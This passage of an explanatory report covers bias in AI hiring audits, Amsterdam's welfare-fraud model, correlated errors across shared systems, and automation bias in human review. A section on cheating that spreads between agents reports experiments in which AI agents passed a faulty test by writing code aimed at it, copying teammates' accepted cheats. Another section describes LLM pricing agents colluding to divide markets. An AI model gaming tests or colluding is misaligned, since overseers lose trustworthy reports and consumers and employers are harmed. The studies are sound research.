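Most of these gaps are smaller than the one among human employers, but a few are larger. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points. The comparison with people is rough because employers in the field experiment decided whether to contact a real applicant, while the models answered a one-word question about a short profile.

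An average gap near zero can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. Each of the later models gave different answers to the two candidates in at least 547 pairs, or about 2%, although the candidates differed only in name. If those differences favour each group equally often, the average gap is zero, but an applicant who lost an interview because of her name has still been discriminated against.

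Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten freely available models to choose between two candidates for the same vacancy. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age, and ran each comparison 20 times, making 121,600 decisions per model. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants. Age made the most difference. In their finished form, all ten models were 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less likely to choose applicants over 45 than those under 35.

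Race, gender and age had a small influence compared with qualifications. In the finished models, they together accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in callback rates, while measures of how well the candidate matched the job accounted for 16.5%. A small influence can still matter to a candidate close to the cut-off, especially if she faces the same bias at every employer.

### Why the audits disagree

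Earlier audits found conflicting results. Bone and colleagues cite two from 2024, one that found discrimination against women and one that found the reverse. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that detected no bias by race or gender, but its CVs also differed in education and experience, which made the effect of race hard to isolate.

Researchers often suspect that the later stages of training affect which group a model favours. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training first shifted models from favouring White applicants to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as developers' methods improved. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, and only one of the models they studied dates from before 2024.

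Bone and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing each model before and after its later training, and the results support it for only some models. Before this training, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 marked down Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and afterwards the bias had almost gone. Without those two models, the average effect on race was close to zero. The average shift towards women was 1.1 points, or 0.5 without one outlier, Nemotron Nano 3.

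Later training had a more consistent effect on age. It lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. The researchers used intermediate versions of one model, Olmo, to trace the change to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example answers. This stage also did the most to improve the model's choice of better-matched candidates, so developers cannot simply leave it out.

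Gao and colleagues did not test for age bias, and an employer who checks only for race and gender bias would miss it. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against older workers, Black applicants and women. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

The format of the request probably affects the size of a bias more than its direction. Models in Gao's audit could accept both applicants in a pair, but those in Bone's had to reject one, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. Yet most models in both audits favoured Black and female applicants. The two audits tested different models, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the model. Models can also favour one position in a list. Bone and colleagues corrected for this by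 showing each candidate first in half of the runs, but a recruiter who runs a comparison only once does not.

The size and direction of the gap depend on the model. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, and the gaps ranged from 2.12 points in favour of White applicants to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. Two Meta models released four months apart differed by almost three points. An audit of one model is therefore poor evidence about the next, and an employer who switches to a newer version would need to repeat the test.

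Results from hiring may not carry over to lending, where the data and the decision are different. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of credit markets by Fuster and colleagues, which examined trained predictors rather than language models. In that study, machine learning predicted borrowers' behaviour more accurately but widened the disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions.

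### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried for several years to avoid these problems. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city gave the model's code and aggregate results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published a technical analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials and critics saw the project.

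The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not reject anyone. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

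Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. Those rates are doubtful because the city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation.

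The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. It reweighted the training data, giving more weight to faulty applications from people with Western nationalities and sound applications from people with non-Western nationalities, and less weight to the rest. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Afterwards, the two rates were nearly equal. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for.

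Amsterdam also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model more often wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants. Before the pilot, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

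In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports found that the biases had reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The high number of flags is easier to explain than the reversed bias. Over half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so a higher threshold would probably have reduced the number of flags.

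openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications independently. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which would have left the city with no direct comparison. Its analysis deserves more weight on performance because it publishes the underlying figures, although the city calculated them and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

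"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the bias. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance in nearly one pilot in five, even if the model treated both groups alike. A city would need many more applications to be confident that a model was fair, and it would be investigating real people based on the model's flags while it collected them.

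Amsterdam stopped the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city's advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the model from the start, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off, and that nobody could check every combination of characteristics.

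Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that their objections also apply to the caseworkers who took over again. The city had tried to correct the model's bias but had not systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

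## What happens when many organisations rely on similar or interacting systems?

If one employer wrongly rejects a job applicant, she can usually apply to another. This helps her much less if the second employer uses the same screening system or one that makes the same mistakes. Mistakes that several systems make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Systems can also affect one another directly, as when two pricing programs react to each other's prices. The evidence on correlated decisions includes millions of real job applications, while much of the evidence on interacting systems comes from simulations and laboratory experiments.

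### Five employers and one applicant

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 40% of suitable applicants. All five reject about 1% of these applicants (0.4⁵) if their errors are independent, but 40% if their errors are identical. If the employers share a single decision in a quarter of cases and decide independently in the rest, all five reject about 11% (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.4⁵). Each employer's own error rate is 40% in all three situations, so an audit of one employer's system could not show which situation applies.

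Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this problem outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share that independent errors would produce. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, identical errors give about 39 and the partly shared verdict gives about 10.5.

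Researchers expected systems built from the same components to fail the same people more often. To test this, they trained models on census and credit records, giving the models either the same training records or separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people, although average error rates were almost identical. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares only groups could miss it.

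Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs of faces, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models built on a shared foundation model. A common supplier is therefore a good reason to test whether systems make the same errors, but it does not show how often they do.

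### Why a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Correlated errors can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two employers who each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates privately or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either private ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second employer to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second employer ranks privately instead, it gets its own first choice unless the other employer has already hired that person, and this independent ranking can make up for a mistake in the algorithm's ranking.

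Suppose three candidates are worth 20, 10 and 0 to either employer. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of one employer's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| | Other employer ranks privately | Other employer uses the algorithm |
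|---|---|---|
| This employer ranks privately | 12.41 | 12.29 |
| This employer uses the algorithm | 12.77 | 12.36 |

Each employer gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each averages 12.36, less than the 12.41 they would get if both ranked privately. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for private rankings of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better on average than that ranking's second candidate. Second, the employer that hires second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

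The loss in this example is under half a percent, and an algorithm that put the best candidate first 64% of the time would remove it, giving both employers an average of 12.69. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates a limit on such losses in a hiring model, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But even a small average loss can harm particular applicants if it falls on the same few people.

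### Evidence from four million applications

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role. The models were conventional predictors rather than language models, and on average they recommended against 42% of applications.

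Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently turned down 42% of its applicants. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. A more careful baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and being recommended for none was more common than this baseline for every number of applications.

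They then reanalysed the 2022 field experiment with fictitious applications to large US companies. Repeated rejections were about as common there as they would be if each company had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs, and the researchers had to treat similar CVs as if they belonged to one person. Still, the result suggests that the overlap at pymetrics came from the shared supplier rather than from hiring in general.

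One likely cause is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days. Different models therefore judged the same results, so one poor performance could hurt someone's applications to several employers. The researchers also found 42 models that were each used by more than one company.

When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people apply for only a few of the available jobs. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely than they had in reality, though not everywhere, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

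The study has no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, so it shows that rejections were correlated but not how many were errors. It also lacks the employers' final decisions, although Bommasani and colleagues think an employer was very likely to reject anyone the model did not recommend.

A shared supplier also complicates checks for discrimination. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the US guideline of at least 0.80. But about 11% of individual positions fell significantly short of the guideline for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

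### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers may offer less protection than employers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may be because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

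Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers each chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got no interview, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

Bone and colleagues measured the same kind of overlap in their experiment on ten freely available models. The experiment covered 76 occupations, with ten pairs of candidates for each. One candidate in every pair had eight variants that differed only in signs of race, gender and age. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The table compares the models before later training (base) and after it (post-trained).

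| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded overall | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If each model's preference had been a coin toss, the rate would have been about 1%. Age mattered most among the post-trained models, which on average excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

Bone and colleagues attribute most of the overall increase to better selection. Models that judge candidates well will tend to agree, just as good recruiters would mostly reject the weaker of two candidates. The correlation between models' choices, averaged over the demographic variants, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. The 17.3% is therefore a poor estimate of wrongful exclusion. The gaps between groups are more troubling, because the eight variants of each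 candidate had the same qualifications.

The design also limits what can be concluded from the exclusion rates. One of the two candidates always had to lose, and all ten models saw the same vacancy and the same rival. A candidate could therefore be "excluded" by losing a single contest, whereas a real applicant would face different rivals for different jobs. When the researchers instead asked for a rating from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across the groups were under 1% for base models and between 47% and 55% for post-trained ones. Post-training increased exclusion in both designs, but the rates clearly depend on how the researchers ask the question.

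The candidates were also synthetic, had short profiles instead of full CVs, and competed only for jobs that usually require a degree. The models had between 14 and 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiment did not test larger models, which might agree more if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues.

### Does monoculture leave more people without work?

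Some researchers doubt that monoculture excludes more people overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers share an algorithm or use 90 different ones, though sharing changes which ten. An employer whose first choice has taken another job will hire the next person on its list, so rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all.

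They also reject the argument that using different algorithms protects a disadvantaged group by making it unlikely that they all share the same bias. A candidate whom every employer ranks second can still get no job if each employer ranks a different person first. Depending on the assumptions, either a single shared algorithm or several different ones can be more likely to exclude a whole group. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because the result comes directly from one ranking.

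The simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this defence. When each employer could hire only one person, successful applicants were happiest with their jobs if all employers used the same model, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job when employers shared a model, but increased it about sevenfold when employers chose at random.

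Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection, that several independent algorithms can together identify good candidates better than one equally accurate algorithm. Combining the algorithms into a single ranking could preserve this benefit, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-employer model, so their disagreement with other critics is about whom monoculture harms rather than whether it can cause harm.

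The argument about numbers works best where the number of places is fixed. Loans are different, because a bank can lend to everyone above its cut-off. If five banks make the same mistake and reject the self-employed cleaner who would have repaid, she gets no loan, and no other borrower necessarily gets one in her place.

A fixed total also does little for someone who is rejected for the same bad reason every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that a mixture of algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. The first answer fails when the algorithm's error concerns something the person cannot change. If every system misreads the pharmacy technician's foreign certificate, another year's experience will not help her much.

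### Systems that react to one another

Systems that share nothing can still cause trouble when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose two online shops sell the same book. One shop's program sets its price 2% below its rival's. The other shop has better reviews, so its program charges 10% more than its rival. Each round of updates multiplies the prices by 1.078 (0.98 × 1.10), so they double in about ten rounds. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they form a feedback loop. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research from 2016 that found automated repricing widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so pricing programs probably often react to one another's prices.

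Programs can also keep prices high without any agreement to do so. Suppose two sellers each earn €10 a week at a high price and €6 a week when they compete. A seller who undercuts the other earns €16 for one week, after which the rival retaliates and both earn €6. Let δ be the value a seller places on a euro next week compared with a euro today. Keeping the price high pays if

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ / (1 − δ),

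which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. A patient enough seller therefore has no reason to undercut, and a program that learns by trial and error may arrive at the same behaviour without exchanging a single message with its rival.

Simulations show that automated systems used by different firms can collude. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to around 2015 and credits a 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues with bringing it wide attention. That paper showed that simple learning programs could settle on prices above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues have since tested whether language models do the same without instructions to collude. *Institutional AI* describes a simulation in which firms run by language models divided markets between them without communicating.

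Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than the ones studied. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the example, a patient seller (δ = 0.8) would keep the price high, but a less patient one (δ = 0.5) would undercut, because it values undercutting at €22 and cooperating at €20. Monoculture could therefore make collusion easier, since sellers who use the same model with similar instructions are more likely to be equally patient. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares, although that alone is not evidence of collusion.

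Similar systems can also fail together in finance. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who argue that lenders' converging methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed. The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues notes that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised the concern that reliance on the same foundation models could make outcomes more uniform. Gensler was describing a possible future problem and did not estimate how likely or how large it would be.

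A failure can also spread from one decision to the next, which researchers call a cascade. If one employer's system wrongly rejects the pharmacy technician, she stays out of work longer. The next employer's system may count the longer gap in her CV against her and reject her too, which lengthens the gap again. This can happen even if the two systems share no supplier, model or training data.

Researchers have begun to classify such risks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) draws on earlier literature and two invented scenarios, one about an electricity grid and the other about social welfare. The patterns it describes include herding by trading agents, collusion, communication that agents develop among themselves, and "implicit social scoring" of people in the welfare system. It also describes chaotic markets caused by a mixture of different agents, so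 replacing a monoculture with more variety could create new problems. Scenarios can help identify unrecorded risks, but they cannot show how often those risks occur.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that can see one another's work may also copy one another's shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments whose design and predictions he registered in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, each a single working session of a model. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by writing code aimed at it.

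Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. One possible reason is that the record showed them a method that worked, whether or not it was marked as accepted.

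Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted. He planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

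These rates come from a narrow setting. All the networks ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. None of the tasks involved a decision about a person, and every problem had a fault that made it impossible to succeed honestly.

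Similar pressures could exist in an agency that handles benefit claims. Suppose its software marks a file as complete once every field is full, and one agent enters zero whenever a claimant's income is missing. Other agents that consult the finished file could do the same, and the agency would pay some people too much. Vaid's results suggest the agency should act before the software approves the file. A warning cut cheating to 20% when the cheat carried no label, but 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted. The agency could therefore check each entry against the claimant's payslips before the software marks the file complete and other agents can see it.

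## Does human review catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors in automated decisions, miss many others and add a few of their own. In experiments, people who receive AI advice usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. A review stage can therefore satisfy the law and still leave almost as many wrong decisions as before.

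### What a reviewer needs

Lawmakers rely on reviewers because a person can notice facts the system never received, listen to the applicant and answer for the outcome. The GDPR and Colorado's law both provide for human review of some automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals have another reason to keep a doctor in charge, because the law has not settled who is liable for a machine's mistake.

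To overturn the wrongful refusal of the self-employed cleaner, a loan officer would need information beyond the score, such as bank statements that show a steady income. He would also need time to read them, enough experience of self-employed borrowers to interpret them, and the authority to approve the loan. Uber could not show that its reviewers had the authority to reverse decisions when they confirmed the closure of drivers' accounts.

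Finally, the reviewer needs an incentive to disagree with the model. If his manager questions every override that ends in a default but never asks about the good customers he turned away, agreeing with the model is safer for him.

### Green's objection, and the case for better design

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that reviewers can do what the rules require. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies describe. Second, by relying on this oversight, the policies give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green also points to practical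 obstacles, saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

His alternative is institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

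Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily but treat this as a design problem. They set out three increasingly demanding aims for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the system than either could alone. They also divide the work between people. In a benefits agency, a caseworker might correct individual decisions, an analyst might look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer might order changes to the system. This division could catch faults that no single reviewer would notice. For example, an analyst could see that a hiring model marks down all foreign certificates when a recruiter reading one rejected application sees only one misjudged certificate.

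Gaube and colleagues offer a framework but do not measure whether it reduces errors, so the framework does not refute Green's first point. The two positions are closer than they seem, though, because Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it reduces harm, which an agency could test, and Green would require the agency to do that test before using the system.

### When review barely reduces the number of errors

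Reviewers can correct many wrong decisions and still barely reduce the total number of errors if they also overturn right decisions. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 5,000 are wrong, and reviewers correct 20% of the wrong decisions but overturn 1% of the right ones. They fix 1,000 errors and introduce 950, which leaves 4,950.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
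| Before review | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Overturned by reviewers | 1,000 | 950 |
| After review | 4,950 | 95,050 |

The reviewers have removed only 50 errors overall. At five minutes a file, they have spent more than 8,300 hours, or about five years of full-time work by one person.

In general, let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and s the share of right decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

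c × e > s × (1 − e).

If a model gets 5% of decisions wrong and reviewers wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions, they must correct more than 19% of its errors to reduce the total. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, they must correct more than 49%. Reviewers who correct 20% of errors would therefore help slightly with the first model but do harm with the second. In 100,000 decisions by the better model, they would correct 400 errors and create 980, raising the total from 2,000 to 2,580.

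The severity of errors matters as well as their number. If the 1,000 corrections restore benefits to people who had lost them, and the 950 new mistakes are small overpayments, the review may well be worthwhile.

An organisation can't judge how well its reviewers catch errors from how often they disagree with the system. In the example, only about half of the reviewers' changes are right, but they could seem careful because they overturn only about 2% of decisions. To measure how well they catch errors, the organisation would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those the reviewers approved, or slip in test cases with known answers.

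### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when it is wrong, is one reason reviewers miss errors. Much of the early evidence comes from medicine. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review of clinical studies in which doctors abandoned a correct judgement after wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a pooled estimate that faulty advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If doctors would otherwise have been wrong in 20 cases out of 100, faulty advice would raise that to about 25. The systems behind these figures were much simpler than today's.

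*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) covers 35 newer experiments with 19,774 participants in total. Some of the effects were very large. In one experiment, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The table shows how often they chose the right category.

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
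|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best readers were far from protected. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the damage, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the left column. In an experiment with 30 doctors reading electrocardiograms, wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among trainee heart specialists and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

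Romeo and Conti selected studies that dealt with automation bias or over-reliance, so their collection shows how large the effect can be but not how common it is. Three of the experiments found no general tendency to follow the machine. In one of these, participants followed the advice selectively, and were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than of teachers with similar scores and Dutch names. A reviewer like that would correct the machine's errors except when they matched a stereotype.

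Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, most with over 15 years' experience, to do a routine task: estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the pathologists repeated the task with an AI's estimates shown to them. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of genetic test.

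In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert switched sides to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, so about 7% of assisted assessments showed automation bias. Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate overall. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it raised the average error of the resulting estimates from 19.4 points to 27.8.

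The assisted round always came second, and no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who estimated 24% the first time might have said 27% two weeks later even without the AI, so some of the 38 harmful switches may be ordinary inconsistency.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Studies of automation bias concentrate on wrong advice, but judging human review as a whole also requires counting the cases in which advice helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine studies that measured performance differently, it used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

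People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they fell short of whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23, and by 0.27 in tasks with fixed options to choose from. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the experiments resemble decision support fairly closely.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with these accuracy rates:

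| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits both rows. If it is right, reviewers will be least useful for decisions that AI systems make better than people, unless the reviewers have information that the system lacks.

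The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, and they will keep adding new studies. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 results from 54 experiments because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20, which is still clearly worse than the better of the two alone.

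The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is some evidence for the result, although the same three researchers designed both. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. Many of the experiments involved creating content, which has little to do with reviewing decisions about people.

Comparison with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because a bank must know whether its officers or its model are more accurate before it can hand lending over to the better one. And where the law gives applicants the right to be heard by a person, the bank can't choose on accuracy alone.

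### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the problem. The radiologists' scores cover only the cases in which the advice was wrong, while the pathologists' 7% is a share of all assessments. For example, if a system is wrong in one case out of ten, and its wrong advice lowers accuracy in those cases by 40 percentage points, the bias adds errors in only 4% of all cases.

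*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that had reached conflicting conclusions about automation bias. It found much weaker evidence of this bias when experts performed tasks like those in their own jobs than when online workers judged unfamiliar cases, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result, which is a plausible but untested explanation for the difference. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely on this explanation too much, since its participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

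Experts can also trust AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Reviewers who trust a system too little change a larger share of its correct decisions to wrong ones, while too much trust leads them to correct a smaller share of its errors.

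Reviewers may catch more errors in experiments than they do at work. The electrocardiogram experiment used single diagnoses that were wrong half the time, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer whose system is right 98 times out of 100 has little reason to expect an error in the next file, and Romeo and Conti note that people tend to trust accurate systems more than they should. Omissions are especially hard to catch. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, people found it harder to notice that the AI had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm.

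### Can reviewers lose the skill they need?

A reviewer who rarely decides alone may gradually become less able to do so. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination for bowel growths that could become cancerous. Researchers compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

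A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also does not show whether the doctors' performance would have recovered after a few weeks without the tool.

A randomised trial could settle the question. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" as the difference between two outcomes:

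outcome without the tool after a period of using it − outcome if the person had never used it.

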